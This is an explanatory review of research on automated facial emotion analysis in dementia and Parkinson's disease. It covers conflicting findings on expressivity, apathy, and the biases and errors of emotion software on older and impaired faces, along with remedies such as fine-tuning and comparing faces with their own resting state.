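In 1991, Asplund and colleagues used the Facial Action Coding System to score the faces of four people with dementia of the Alzheimer's type under pleasant and unpleasant conditions. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang report that the patients made fewer of the complex expressions that people associate with emotions. Researchers who later filmed people with severe dementia during daily care also found reduced expression. Asplund's team later compared two methods of interpreting such faces. According to *Detecting Dementia from Face-Related Features with Automated Computational Methods*, the methods disagreed, and the cues in the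 patients' faces were fewer or less clear.

Cannavacciuolo and colleagues also found a loss of expression when they asked people to pose six emotions. Each participant first described an occasion when they had felt each emotion, which reduced the risk of misunderstanding. Neurologists who looked at still pictures of the poses recognised disgust, fear, happiness and sadness less often in the 24 people with Alzheimer's disease than in the 24 healthy people. Patients with lower scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, tended to have stiffer faces.

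Other studies found the opposite or no significant difference. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang describe a study in which people with Alzheimer's-type dementia reacted to sad vignettes with more negative expressions than healthy people did. Gerłowska, Dmitruk and Rejdak (2021), in *Facial emotion mimicry in older adults with and without cognitive impairments*, asked 25 older people who were healthy or had mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease to copy 49 photographs of expressions. The groups did not differ significantly, but they were so small that only very large differences would have been detectable.

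Seidl and colleagues (2012) found that apathy may explain the conflict. They showed emotional and neutral pictures to people with Alzheimer's disease and counted their facial expressions. Worse cognition at first seemed to go with less specific facial expressions, but when the researchers took apathy into account, it went with more expression. Apathy went with less expression, even among patients with similar cognitive decline.

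A reversal like this can happen if apathy is more common among patients with worse cognition. Suppose severe dementia adds three expressions to a ten-minute recording and apathy removes six:

| | Expressions without apathy | Expressions with apathy | Share with apathy | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild dementia | 10 | 4 | 20% | 8.8 |
| Severe dementia | 13 | 7 | 80% | 8.2 |

The severely ill patients move less on average, but each one moves more than a mildly ill patient who is equally apathetic. Researchers who do not measure apathy could find either a decrease or an increase in movement, depending on how many apathetic patients they recruit.

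### 493 people looking at pictures

Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment*, ran a much larger study at Emory University in Atlanta. They combined 258 people from a study of healthy brain ageing with 235 people from clinics linked to an Alzheimer's research centre. In the clinic group, 74 people had dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, 61 had mild cognitive impairment due to it, and 64 had dementia or mild impairment from other causes, including vascular disease, frontotemporal dementia and alcohol. Most of the rest had memory complaints without a diagnosed impairment.

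The researchers grouped everyone by their score on a 30-point cognitive test rather than by diagnosis, and counted the 256 people who scored 24 or less as impaired. At least 21 of these must have come from the study of healthy ageing, because the clinics supplied only 235 people.

Each participant sat about 35 centimetres from a tablet and looked at 20 pictures of everyday scenes, landscapes or art for five seconds each. They then saw the same pictures with one object added or removed. The researchers had not chosen the pictures to provoke emotion, and asked participants only to enjoy them. The tablet's camera filmed their faces, and a neural network trained on about 400,000 photographs from AffectNet gave every frame a probability for each of seven emotions. The researchers averaged these probabilities over the recording.

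Impaired people scored higher for sadness, marginally higher for anger, and lower for happiness. They also scored lower for neutral, so the researchers concluded that impaired people's faces were more expressive overall. The differences remained among the 408 participants who were not depressed according to a questionnaire.

A face can get a low neutral score without moving. If a woman's lip corners droop with age, the network might score her resting face as 0.6 neutral, 0.3 sad and 0.1 for everything else. If she never moves her face during the test, her average neutral score is 0.6. A man with a smoother face might score 0.9 for neutral at rest and smile at two of the pictures, bringing his average down to 0.85. By this measure, the woman is more expressive. Jiang's team found no significant change in participants' expressions over the course of the test, which is equally consistent with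 a difference in how the faces looked at rest and a difference in how they reacted.

Age may explain some of that difference. The impaired group was almost six years older on average (73.3 against 67.5), and networks tend to make more mistakes on older faces. Age alone separated the two groups better than the emotion scores did (AUC 0.669 against 0.609). Adding the network's more detailed description of the face did not significantly improve on age alone.

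Stress is another possible explanation, because participants took the cognitive test before their first recording and impaired people may have found it upsetting. The researchers checked this with repeat sessions that had no test beforehand. The faces separated the two groups about equally well in both kinds of session, but the AUCs of 0.540 and 0.526 were both close to chance, so the comparison does little to rule out stress.

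The researchers did not exclude people with Parkinson's disease dementia or the related dementia with Lewy bodies, both of which can stiffen the face. Including these people should have made the impaired group look less expressive, so it cannot explain the result. The analysis did not account for apathy.

### 60 people watching film clips

A Taiwanese team, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), reached nearly the opposite result in *AI-Assisted Analysis of Spontaneous Affective Facial Responses for Cognitive Status Assessment*. They compared 20 healthy people, 20 with mild cognitive impairment and 20 with dementia. Participants relaxed their faces for five seconds to provide a neutral baseline, then watched two cheerful clips, did the memory and arithmetic items of the Mini-Mental State Examination, and watched a sad clip about a real-life event.

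The software labelled each frame with one of seven emotions. The researchers counted happiness and surprise as positive, and anger, disgust, fear and sadness as negative. To register a response, the software had to label most of the last second's frames as something other than neutral, and the face had to differ clearly from the person's own baseline for more than two seconds. These are the shares of people whose response matched what the researchers expected:

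| Situation | Healthy | Mild impairment | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful clip, 14 seconds | 65% | 20% | 0% |
| Cheerful clip, 52 seconds | 75% | 45% | 20% |
| Sad clip, 48 seconds | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Memory and arithmetic test | 50% | 15% | 10% |

Almost everyone else with impairment had a neutral face during the clips. None of the people with dementia looked negative during a cheerful clip or positive during the sad one, so the software detected a lack of expression rather than mismatched expressions.

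A weak or brief expression is unlikely to meet the detection rule, which does not count a smile that lasts one second. The software also shrank each face to 48 by 48 pixels, so one pixel covers about 3 millimetres of an adult face, and a faint smile may move the mouth corners less than that. The zero for the short clip therefore means that nobody with dementia gave a clear, sustained smile within 14 seconds. Four of the 20 did so during the longer clip. Some may have needed more time, but the longer clip also had different content and may have been funnier.

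Yang's team accepted only people aged 50 to 75. They excluded anyone who had Parkinson's disease or facial paralysis after a stroke, took psychiatric medication that could substantially affect the face, or was too impaired to complete the tests. These rules remove some other causes of a still face, but they also leave out people with advanced dementia and the many patients over 75. The team did not separate Alzheimer's disease from other dementias, and did not measure apathy or depression.

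The healthy group was younger than the other two, with an average age of 61.5 against about 70, and 60% of its members had a college education, against 5% of those with dementia. The researchers adjusted for age and education when they compared response times, and the differences remained, but they did not adjust the percentages in the table. Some healthy volunteers were recruited through friends and colleagues, and may have felt more at ease in the hospital than the patients did.

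### What is the right face for a memory test?

Most people would agree that a smile fits a cheerful clip, but it is much less clear which expression fits subtracting numbers in front of a psychologist. Yang's team counted negative expressions as fitting, or "congruent", because difficult tasks can cause effort, frustration and uncertainty, and counted positive expressions as incongruent. The researchers acknowledge that negative expressions may have other causes, and they did not ask participants how they felt.

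Someone else could reasonably have chosen differently. A person might smile from embarrassment after forgetting a word, or look surprised by a question, and a person who is concentrating might keep a still face. The researchers' own counts give very different results under each assumption:

| Expression treated as fitting | Healthy | Mild impairment | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 50% | 15% | 10% |
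| Positive | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| Neutral | 15% | 55% | 70% |

If a smile is the appropriate response, the groups hardly differ, since 35% and 20% are seven and four people. If a neutral face is appropriate, the people with dementia respond best. Impaired people's faces changed less during the test, but whether their emotional responses were less appropriate depends on which expression the researchers assumed in advance was appropriate.

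### How the results could fit together

The two automated studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Jiang's team averaged the appearance of the whole face, while Yang's team looked for changes from each person's own resting face. A patient whose face looks slightly sad and rarely moves would count as expressive in Jiang's study and unresponsive in Yang's. Jiang's team also used networks that had not been trained on patients' faces, and Yang's team probably did too. Bergamasco, Coletta and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Facial Emotion Analysis for Early and Differential Diagnosis of Dementia*, point out that no large collection of labelled faces includes people with cognitive impairment.

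Jiang and colleagues offer another explanation. People find slight negative expressions harder to recognise than smiles, so an observer may notice that a patient smiles less but miss that the patient also looks a little sadder, and therefore report an overall loss of expression. This could explain some of the older findings that relied on general impressions, but not Yang's, because that study also used software to score faces.

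The task also matters, because a film clip can evoke the intended emotion only if the viewer follows the story, and dementia makes that harder. Satler, Uribe and colleagues (2010), in *Emotion Processing for Arousal and Neutral Content in Alzheimer's Disease*, showed a neutral story and an emotional one to 14 people with Alzheimer's disease and to healthy people. The healthy people rated the two stories differently for emotion, but the patients' ratings did not differ significantly. The patients may not have understood why the emotional story was sad, or may have had trouble using the rating scale. Either way, a still face during a story is poor evidence that someone can no longer show emotion.

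Responding to single pictures requires less memory. In *Emotional experience and facial expression in Alzheimer's disease*, Burton and Kaszniak (2006) showed emotional pictures to 13 patients and 21 healthy people, and both groups gave similar ratings of how pleasant and intense their feelings were. Electrodes on the face recorded similar activity in the frowning muscle, but in the smiling muscle patients showed the reverse of the healthy pattern across the pictures. Software that relies on smiles could therefore misjudge a patient whose reported feelings are similar to those of healthy people.

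The stage and type of dementia could make patients either more or less expressive. Damage to the brain regions behind the forehead that restrain reactions may make patients more expressive, especially under stress, and *Predicting neuropsychiatric symptoms of persons with dementia in a day care center* links such disinhibition to loss of brain tissue just above the eyes. Damage to areas that control movement would make patients less expressive. In Yang's study, however, people with mild impairment and people with dementia did not differ significantly in any of the four situations, so stage alone is unlikely to explain the conflicting findings.

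### Apathy

Apathy can affect a person's interests, emotions and contact with other people. As with depression, people with apathy may give up hobbies and withdraw from friends, but depression brings sadness and other negative feelings, while apathy blunts emotion. Zeghari, König and colleagues (2021) warn in *Correlations Between Facial Expressivity and Apathy in Elderly People With Neurocognitive Disorders* that antidepressants can make apathy worse. They also cite research linking apathy to faster decline and earlier death in nursing homes, although a rapidly advancing disease could cause both the apathy and the decline.

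Zeghari's team tested whether apathy shows in the face. In Nice, 63 people, most with mild or major cognitive disorders, described a happy and an unhappy event from their lives, for up to a minute each. Only 11 had Alzheimer's disease. OpenFace scored 17 action units, and the researchers compared the scores with clinicians' ratings of apathy, adjusting for depression and cognitive impairment. They had tried emotion labels instead, but found them unsatisfactory on older faces.

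People with more emotional blunting moved their faces less intensely during the unhappy story, with a weak correlation of −0.26. The researchers then analysed each action unit separately for men and women, and found stronger correlations, between −0.33 and −0.63. These call for caution because the team examined 544 correlations (17 action units, two ways of measuring each, two stories, four apathy scores and two sexes). Chance alone would make about 27 of them significant at the usual threshold, which is the number in the published table. But chance would produce positive and negative correlations about equally often, and all 27 were negative. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that apathetic people's faces move less, but poor evidence about which movements are affected.

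Clinicians probably look at the patient's face when they judge emotional blunting, so some agreement between their ratings and the software's measurements is to be expected. The correlation also can't be used to tell whether apathetic people feel less or only show less. Many people with Parkinson's disease still feel emotions that their faces no longer show, but that reassurance may not apply here, because emotional blunting by definition includes reduced feeling.

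### What a person feels when they can no longer say

Patients in the early stages can usually say how they feel. Medical Xpress (2014) describes a University of Iowa experiment in which people with Alzheimer's disease watched sad and happy films. They continued to feel sad or happy even though they could not remember the films. Ten of the patients had very mild dementia and seven had mild dementia, according to *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*, a summary by the Danish dementia centre Videnscenter for Demens. A patient who looks upset for no visible reason may be feeling a real emotion whose cause they have forgotten.

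Self-reports become harder to interpret as the illness affects memory and language. For *Incongruences Between Facial Expression and Self-Reported Emotional Reactivity in Frontotemporal Dementia*, researchers in California showed an amusing, a sad and a disgusting film to 36 healthy people and to patients with several kinds of dementia, including 21 with Alzheimer's disease. Trained coders who didn't know the diagnoses scored the viewers' faces, and the viewers rated ten emotions as "not at all", "a little" or "a lot". During the amusing film, people with Alzheimer's disease showed less emotion on their faces, relative to what they reported, than healthy people. The gap was not significant across all three films together, and it came more from the patients' higher ratings (0.95 against 0.03 for healthy people on a standardised scale) than from their less expressive faces (−0.31 against 0.09).

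Higher ratings do not necessarily mean stronger feelings. A patient who answers "a lot" to every question will seem to have enjoyed the comedy, even if he understood none of it. To check for this, the researchers added up the ratings that did not suit the film, such as pride or enthusiasm after a sad scene. Carers can do something similar by asking the same question on a good day and a bad day. If the answer never changes, they can learn little from it about how the person feels.

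Researchers have reasons to think that people still feel emotion after they lose the ability to describe it. *Happiness, positive emotions, and subjective well-being in dementia* (2024) notes that music, photographs and film clips have elicited happiness in people with dementia, and that the brain networks involved in positive emotion do not overlap with the areas that typically shrink. The review responds to the objection that people cannot be called happy if they cannot judge their life as a whole. This may be true of life satisfaction, which requires some reflection, but enjoying a song does not. The anatomical evidence is indirect, however, because an intact brain region does not show what a particular person feels.

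*Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias* reports that people's own accounts of their daily emotions remain valid and reliable even in later stages. This is a good reason to keep asking patients how they feel for as long as they can answer, but it does not help with those who no longer speak.

For those patients, clinicians turn to carers. In the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, a carer rates how often symptoms such as depression occur, from 1 to 4, and how severe they are, from 1 to 3. The two ratings are multiplied to give a score for each symptom. Carers can draw on weeks of observation and their knowledge of what the person used to enjoy, but they also read the person's face and may mistake an apathetic patient's stillness for contentment or sadness. Software trained on carers' scores may learn the same mistakes. Some items on observers' pain scales also require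 interpretation, asking the observer to infer a state of mind, while others describe facial movements, according to *Facial Pain Expression in Dementia*.

Physiological measures do not depend on what patients say or how observers judge them. The Californian researchers recorded heartbeat, pulse, skin conductance and body movement, and compared each person's readings during the films with their readings at rest. The average response was somewhat higher in people with Alzheimer's disease than in healthy people (0.50 against −0.19), but the groups in the study did not differ significantly overall. The result gives no sign that patients had stopped reacting physically, but it cannot show whether they were amused or distressed. The sensors may also upset patients with advanced dementia.

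A person's behaviour can show what they like or dislike even when neither a carer nor a camera can tell exactly what they feel. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which people in the middle and late stages of dementia made fewer expressions than expected, but their expressions still matched their likes and dislikes. A carer could play a woman her favourite music on some afternoons and not on others, and note whether she smiles, hums, turns away or becomes restless. If the pattern repeats, it is evidence of a preference.

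## Errors when software trained on typical faces is used on patients

Emotion software can misjudge a patient's feelings because it measures the face inaccurately, for instance by placing the corner of the mouth too low. It can also misjudge them when its measurements are accurate, if the face no longer shows what the person feels. Better training data can make the measurements more accurate, but it cannot help the software detect a feeling that does not show on the face at all.

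### Faces the software does not find

A program gives no score for a frame in which it finds no face. Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAIN*, tested face detection in FaceReader 9.1 with portraits of invented people. They used an image generator to make 5,355 pairs of pictures, each showing one person first with a neutral face and then in pain or doing something else, such as laughing. Some of these people looked 20 to 35 years old and the others 75 to 93.

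FaceReader found no face in 1.2% of the generated portraits of young people and 6.8% of those of older people. It failed more often on faces in pain (12.4%) than on neutral ones (1.2%), and more often on faces generated as Black (11.4%) than on those generated as White (1.0%). Another program, Py-Feat, detected the faces with almost complete confidence, so poor picture quality does not explain the failures. However, generated portraits may differ from photographs in ways that affect one program more than another, so FaceReader's failure rates on real patients could be higher or lower.

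Losing frames can also bias the results from the rest of a recording. Suppose a camera records 1,000 frames of a man in a care home, and he is in pain in 100 of them and has a neutral face in the rest. Among the faces drawn as Black, FaceReader failed to score 29.9% of those in pain and 3.7% of the neutral ones. At those rates it would score 70 of the man's pain frames and 867 of his neutral ones, so pain would appear in 7.5% of the scored frames instead of 10%. More generally, Guan and Yin (2026) write in *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* that excluding poor frames can bias a result if frames drop out more often in people with worse symptoms.

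### Misplaced landmarks

*Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) compared seven methods of placing landmarks on the faces of 44 cognitively healthy older adults and 42 with dementia. The images came from videos of the participants lying at rest and then moving with the help of a physiotherapist, who was looking for painful areas. The researchers took eight frames of each person and marked 68 points on each frame by hand. They counted a frame as a success if a method's points were, on average, no further from the hand-marked ones than 5% of the face's diagonal. That is about a centimetre on an adult face, a lenient threshold for software that has to detect a faint smile.

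All seven methods did worse on people with dementia, by 8 to 22 percentage points. One leading method, the Face Alignment Network, succeeded on 82% of frames of healthy people and 62% of frames of people with dementia. The gap was wider around the mouth, eyes and nose than around the jaw and brows. Taati, Zhao and colleagues (2019) had already found a similar gap on faces seen from the front, in *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations*.

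Dementia may not account for the whole difference. *Unobtrusive Pain Monitoring in Older Adults with Dementia* (Rezaei, Moturu and colleagues, 2021) used 95 people from the same recordings. Those with dementia were older on average (82.5 years against 75.5). They also lived in long-term care, while the healthy people lived at home, so frailty may have played a part.

The percentages come from seven older methods, dating from 1998 to 2018, and newer programs place landmarks more accurately on standard photographs. The age of the people in the training pictures remains a problem. One collection that developers use for action units covers ages 18 to 29 and another covers 18 to 50, while the average resident in long-term care is over 83.

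A program that works with coordinates treats a mouth corner placed too low as a downturned mouth. Misplaced landmarks can also affect programs that classify the picture directly, because the face may not be straightened correctly. Rezaei and colleagues found that landmarks quickly became less accurate as people turned away from the camera, which badly distorted the straightened faces. They discarded 35% of their frames, either for this reason or because the software had found no face.

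### Action units that suggest pain

Rezaei's team wanted to detect pain in people with severe dementia, who often cannot report it. Pain is not one of the usual emotion labels, but the software has to measure the same kinds of facial movement, and trained people had coded these faces frame by frame, which allows a direct check. The researchers used an established index:

pain score = AU4 + the higher of AU6 and AU7 + the higher of AU9 and AU10 + AU43

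AU4 is a lowered brow, AU6 raised cheeks, AU7 tightened eyelids, AU9 a wrinkled nose, AU10 a raised upper lip and AU43 closed eyes. Closed eyes are scored 0 or 1 and each other movement 0 to 5, so the total ranges from 0 to 16.

OpenFace's scores correlated only weakly with human coders' scores in people with dementia (0.18), while two human coders agreed with each other far better (0.91). OpenFace's correlation with the human coders was also 0.18 in healthy older people, so age and difficult filming conditions probably mattered more than dementia. The study used a version of OpenFace older than 3.0. Rezaei's team also tried FaceReader but left out its results because it performed so poorly.

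An action-unit program can also wrongly detect pain in a neutral face. When Taati and colleagues ran FaceReader on their generated portraits, neutral faces averaged 2.9 on the pain index and faces in pain averaged 6.7. A neutral face should score close to 0. Rezaei's team counted any score of 2 or more as pain, so a neutral portrait with the average score would be classified as in pain.

Software can also miss real differences. Guan and Yin describe a study of clinical interviews in which human coders saw less of the smiling movement (AU12) when depression was more severe, but the software's scores for the same movement did not differ significantly.

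### Resting faces labelled sad or angry

Wang tested five emotion networks on 2,052 studio photographs, in which 171 adults aged 19 to 80 posed six expressions. All five were 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the 57 people aged 69 or over than on the 58 aged 31 or under. The two networks trained on AffectNet labelled about 78% of the older faces correctly, and the three trained on RAF-DB labelled between 47% and 63% correctly. Other researchers tested four commercial programs on the same photographs in 2021, and those programs also did worst on older adults.

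Older faces were harder for people too. Human raters recognised 85% of the expressions on young faces and 76% on older ones. The networks lost much more accuracy than people on some expressions and less on others. The table gives the fall in accuracy from young to older faces in percentage points, leaving out the label "surprised" because the raters did not have that option:

| Expression | People | AffectNet networks | RAF-DB networks |
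|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11 | 61 | 10 |
| Happy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sad | 13 | 11 | 1 |
| Angry | 11 | −2 (a gain) | 19 |
| Afraid | 2 | 0 | 37 |
| Disgusted | 13 | 1 | 31 |
| All | 9 | 12 | 16 |

The AffectNet networks labelled 93% of young neutral faces correctly but only 31% of older ones. They labelled 62% of the older neutral faces as sad or angry. Most of these faces were clear to human viewers. The networks mislabelled 56% even of the older neutral faces that at least 90% of raters had recognised as neutral.

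If a camera in a care home recorded 100 frames of an older woman resting in a chair, software with the average rates of the two AffectNet networks would label 31 frames as neutral, 32 as sad, 30 as angry and 7 as something else. A carer who saw only the summary might conclude that she had been upset most of the time. If a young person sat in the same chair, the software would label about 93 frames as neutral.

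In practice, the errors would probably not be spread so evenly. The rates come from two neutral photographs of each person, and the features that lead a network to label a resting face sad, such as the set of the mouth, change little between frames. The software might label one resident neutral in 95 frames and her neighbour sad in 95. Filming for longer would not correct the neighbour's result, because the extra frames would repeat the error.

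The RAF-DB networks would do much better on a resting face, but they lost most of their accuracy on fear, disgust and anger, so they could miss a resident's fright. The training photographs made more difference than the design of the network. For the two designs that Wang tested with both collections, switching from RAF-DB to AffectNet raised accuracy on older faces by 15 to 17 points, while switching designs changed it by less than 2.

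The photographs show posed expressions by people who were not patients. Illness could make the errors larger or smaller. For example, Parkinson's disease flattens the folds between the nose and mouth, which might make a network less likely to classify a resting face as angry. But the same error may help explain the low neutral scores of the cognitively impaired people in Jiang's tablet study, because its software was also trained on AffectNet.

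### One photograph of people with Parkinson's disease

In Parkinson's disease, a more likely error is to conclude from a still face that the person feels nothing. Tadokoro and Abe (2021), in *Detecting facial characteristics of Parkinson’s disease by novel artificial intelligence (AI) softwares*, analysed photographs of 97 Japanese patients and 96 healthy people. The researchers took one photograph of each person in a consulting room and gave no special instructions, according to Okayama University's *At Face Value* (2021). The software was Microsoft's Azure Face, and Ray, in *Facial Recognition Program IDs Parkinson’s Patients as Older, Expressionless*, gives its scores. The last row of the table is what remains if the scores add up to 100%:

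| Azure Face score | Parkinson's disease | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Expressionless | 88.9% | 76.6% |
| Happy | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| All other emotions together | 6.4% | 4.9% |

These figures are probably average scores, not shares of people, because no whole number of people out of 97 comes to 4.7%. Okayama University's *Studying Parkinson's disease with face-recognition software* (2021) reports that contempt, surprise, disgust, anger and fear did not differ between the groups. Azure Face therefore showed no sign of the error that the AffectNet networks made with older faces, even though it estimated the patients to be 2.4 years older than they were.

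The lower happiness score is believable as a description of the patients' faces. Many people smile when someone points a camera at them, and hypomimia makes a smile smaller or prevents it. But the score does not show that the patients were less happy. The healthy people may have smiled out of politeness, and some patients may have tried to smile without the camera detecting it. Others may have been depressed, and the scores cannot distinguish these patients from the rest.

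Software can measure faces accurately and still misjudge emotions. Suppose 80 healthy people and 80 patients enjoy a film, and a program correctly detects who smiles visibly but records everyone else as having disliked the film. If 90% of the healthy people smile visibly, the program is wrong about 8 of them. If only 40% of the patients do, it is wrong about 48.

A general multimodal AI model might label a woman with a masked face happy because she is sitting behind a birthday cake. That label may be right more often than one based on her face alone, but a carer who can see the cake learns nothing new about her from it. A good test would be to show a model the same faces against different backgrounds and compare its answers with what the patients said they felt. Guan and Yin, whose review mainly covers depression, describe such large general-purpose models as a research direction and write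 that studies still have to show how much the models add to simpler methods.

### Training on patients' faces

The most direct way to improve the measurements is to continue training a network on faces like those it will be used on, which engineers call fine-tuning. Asgarian and colleagues retrained four landmark methods on their own pictures, always testing on people whose pictures they had left out. The table shows the share of frames on which each method succeeded:

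| Method | Healthy, before | Healthy, after | Dementia, before | Dementia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face Alignment Network | 82% | 96% | 62% | 90% |
| Active appearance model | 88% | 94% | 72% | 84% |
| Constrained local neural field | 72% | 88% | 63% | 76% |
| Coarse-to-fine shape searching | 80% | 57% | 66% | 37% |

Asgarian's team concluded that retraining improves results for both groups but cannot reduce the gap between them. For the Face Alignment Network, this is true only of the ratio between failure rates. After retraining, the network still failed more than twice as often on people with dementia (10% of frames against 4%), but the gap in success rates shrank from 20 percentage points to 6. The last method in the table became much worse, probably because the researchers trained it from scratch on fewer than 700 pictures. For the Face Alignment Network, they kept the original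 training and adjusted only the last of its four stages.

Wang also found that retraining only a network's final layer, which turns the network's description of a face into emotion labels, was enough to narrow the accuracy gap between young and older faces. She froze the other layers, trained one version of the final layer on photographs of 36 young people and another on photographs of 36 older people, and tested both on people in neither training set. The version trained on young faces was 11 to 21 points less accurate on older people than on young ones. The gap was at most 4 points for the version trained on older faces. The frozen layers therefore already contained the information needed to label older faces, but the released networks used it poorly.

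Some of the improvement had nothing to do with age. As released, one AffectNet network labelled 78% of older faces correctly. This rose to 88% after Wang replaced its final layer with one trained only on photographs of young people from the same studio. The comparison is rough because the new layer did not have "surprised" as an option, but it suggests that a care home would benefit from training pictures that match its lighting and cameras as well as its residents' ages.

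Fine-tuning may not need many patients. Researchers working on facial palsy, a paralysis of the facial muscles, fine-tuned a facial landmark network on eight photographs of one person, and it performed better on other patients. Performance stopped improving after 320 photographs of 40 people. A network trained on one annotator's landmarks matched other annotators less well, but averaging several annotators' landmarks reduced this problem.

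Computer-generated faces could add to the supply of training pictures. Taati and colleagues added pictures of 2,895 invented older people to the real pictures they used to train a pain detector, and tested it on real older adults with and without dementia. The detector's AUC hardly changed (0.775 to 0.778). Its average precision, which is roughly the share of its alerts that are correct, averaged over all thresholds, rose from 0.345 to 0.369. Guessing would give about 0.125, because one frame in eight showed pain. The improvement was small, and even the better detector would raise many false alarms, but the computer-generated pictures cost less than $800 to make and put no burden on patients.

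Emotion labels are harder to obtain than landmarks because someone has to decide which emotion to assign to each patient's face. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025) describes a collection of pictures of 95 people with Parkinson's disease showing the six basic expressions. If the patients posed these expressions, a network could learn what a patient's deliberate smile looks like, but hypomimia affects spontaneous smiles more. If onlookers supply the labels, the network could learn their tendency to see sadness in a masked face. Patients' own reports would be the best labels, but if amusement and boredom produce the same still face in a patient, a network cannot learn to distinguish them.

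### Comparing a face with its own resting state

An older person's resting face may have deep lines between the brows and slightly narrowed eyes. If a program scores the lowered brow at 2 and the tightened eyelids at 1, the pain score is 3 when the person is not in pain, and a program that counts 2 or more as pain will be wrong. If pain raises the brow score to 3 and the upper lip score to 1, the total becomes 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Subtracting the resting score gives 0 at rest and 2 during pain, so the same threshold is correct in both cases.

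Rezaei and colleagues built this comparison into their network, which takes two frames of the same person, one at rest and one that may show pain. The first layer processes both frames, the network subtracts one result from the other, and the remaining layers estimate how much the pain score has changed. They repeated this with five resting frames and averaged the estimates.

To test whether it mattered that the paired frames came from the same person, the researchers trained another version on pairs from different people. They then tested both versions on frames of the same person. In people with dementia, the correlation with the human coders was 0.48 for the version trained on same-person pairs and 0.32 for the version trained on different people. In healthy older people, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.36.

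Subtracting each person's average face from every picture before another network scored it raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.50 in healthy older people, but only from 0.31 to 0.33 in people with dementia. The average may be a poor substitute for a resting face because it includes grimaces and turned heads from the whole recording, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

Their own network did better over longer periods. When they took the highest score in each 20-second stretch, the correlation with the coders was 0.82 in people with dementia and 0.70 in healthy older people. But the network was still worse at deciding whether a stretch showed pain in people with dementia, with an F1 score of 0.63 against 0.75 in healthy older people. In the later tests by Taati and colleagues, before they added the invented faces, the AUC for single frames was 0.79 in people with dementia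 and 0.76 in healthy older people. Training on patients and comparing each person with their own resting face can therefore remove the disadvantage on some measures. These tests concerned pain, which tends to produce larger and more standard movements than contentment or worry.

Subtracting a person's resting face depends on having a good resting picture. Rezaei's team used frames that trained coders had scored as free of pain, but in a care home someone would have to choose the picture without that help. Yang's team in Taiwan asked people to relax their faces for five seconds, but a person with advanced dementia may not follow the request. If a resident was already in pain or depressed on the day of admission, subtracting that day's face would hide the problem from then on. For someone with Parkinson's disease, the result also depends on whether levodopa was working when staff took the picture.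 Resting faces also change over the years, so an old picture can become inaccurate.

Subtracting a baseline also does not compensate for a weak smile. Suppose a patient scores 0.05 for happiness at rest and 0.25 for the broadest smile they can manage. A program that requires a score of 0.3 will never register a smile. It could instead divide each change from rest by the patient's own range, which is 0.20, so that a score of 0.15 would count as (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.20, or half of the patient's full smile. However, this would also make measurement errors five times as large, so an error of 0.05 would become 0.25.

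### Leaving doubtful faces without a label

A confidence threshold protects patients only if the network is well calibrated, and Wang found that some networks are worse calibrated on older faces. She measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. For the three RAF-DB networks, it was 0.10 to 0.20 on young faces and 0.18 to 0.33 on older ones.

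For the weakest of these networks, accuracy fell from 62% on young faces to 47% on older ones, while the calibration error rose from 0.20 to 0.33. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence would have been about 81% on young faces and 80% on older ones. Because its confidence would have hardly fallen as it made more mistakes, a confidence threshold that suited young faces would let through many errors on older faces.

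The AffectNet networks had accurate confidence figures at every age, with errors of 0.03 to 0.06. But Wang's photographs contained equal numbers of six expressions, whereas residents of a care home have resting faces most of the time. One of the AffectNet networks labelled 80% of sad older faces as sad, but also 34% of resting ones. At those rates, among 100 sad and 100 resting faces, 80 of the 114 labelled "sad" would be sad, or 70%. If the network scored 1,000 frames from a day room, of which 50 showed sadness and the rest showed resting faces, it would label 40 sad frames correctly and 323 resting frames wrongly, so only 11% of its "sad" labels would be right. Confidence figures that were accurate on Wang's photographs would therefore be far too high in the day room.

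Clinicians would also need to know what share of frames the program left out and whether that share changed between visits. If a patient's face becomes harder to analyse as the illness advances, an apparently stable result may be based on fewer and fewer usable frames.

A confidence threshold would do little to prevent errors in people with hypomimia (reduced facial movement), because the software may label a still face "neutral" with 90% confidence. That label may describe the face correctly, but the error occurs when someone takes it to mean that the person feels nothing. For a patient with known hypomimia, the program could withhold emotion labels whatever its confidence and report only how much the face moved compared with earlier recordings of the same person.

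## Diagnosing illness from the face

Developers build software that diagnoses illness from the face by training a program on recordings of patients and healthy people, each labelled with a diagnosis. The program learns which measurements separate the two groups. These may include emotion scores, which can be useful even when they are wrong. *Unmasking Parkinson's Disease with Smiles* (Adnan, Islam and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which an emotion classifier worked well on healthy people but often mistook the expressions of 17 people with Parkinson's disease for neutral ones. A program meant to detect the disease could use the excess of "neutral" labels as evidence.

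Mouse, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in facial expressions can distinguish Parkinson's disease via Bayesian inference*, used FaceReader to help identify Parkinson's disease. They filmed 18 patients and 18 healthy people doing 26 short speech tests, ran the clips through the program and gave 16 of the resulting variables to a statistical model that estimated who had the disease. This method does not depend on whether patients with high sadness scores were sad.

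A weakness of this approach is that a classifier will use any difference between the groups that helps to distinguish them, such as age or filming location.

### Parkinson's disease from a smile

Adnan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Rochester in New York State, collected webcam videos from 1,059 people. Of these, 256 had Parkinson's disease: 165 had a clinical diagnosis and 91 reported having the disease. Participants smiled as expressively as they could, held the smile for a few seconds and relaxed, three times in a row, then did the same with disgust and surprise. OpenFace and a second toolkit, MediaPipe, measured action units and distances such as the width of the mouth in every frame, and the researchers calculated the mean, variance and unpredictability of each measurement. Smiles distinguished people with Parkinson's from those without it better than the other expressions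 did. The most informative measurement was the average strength of the lip corner puller, which was lower in patients.

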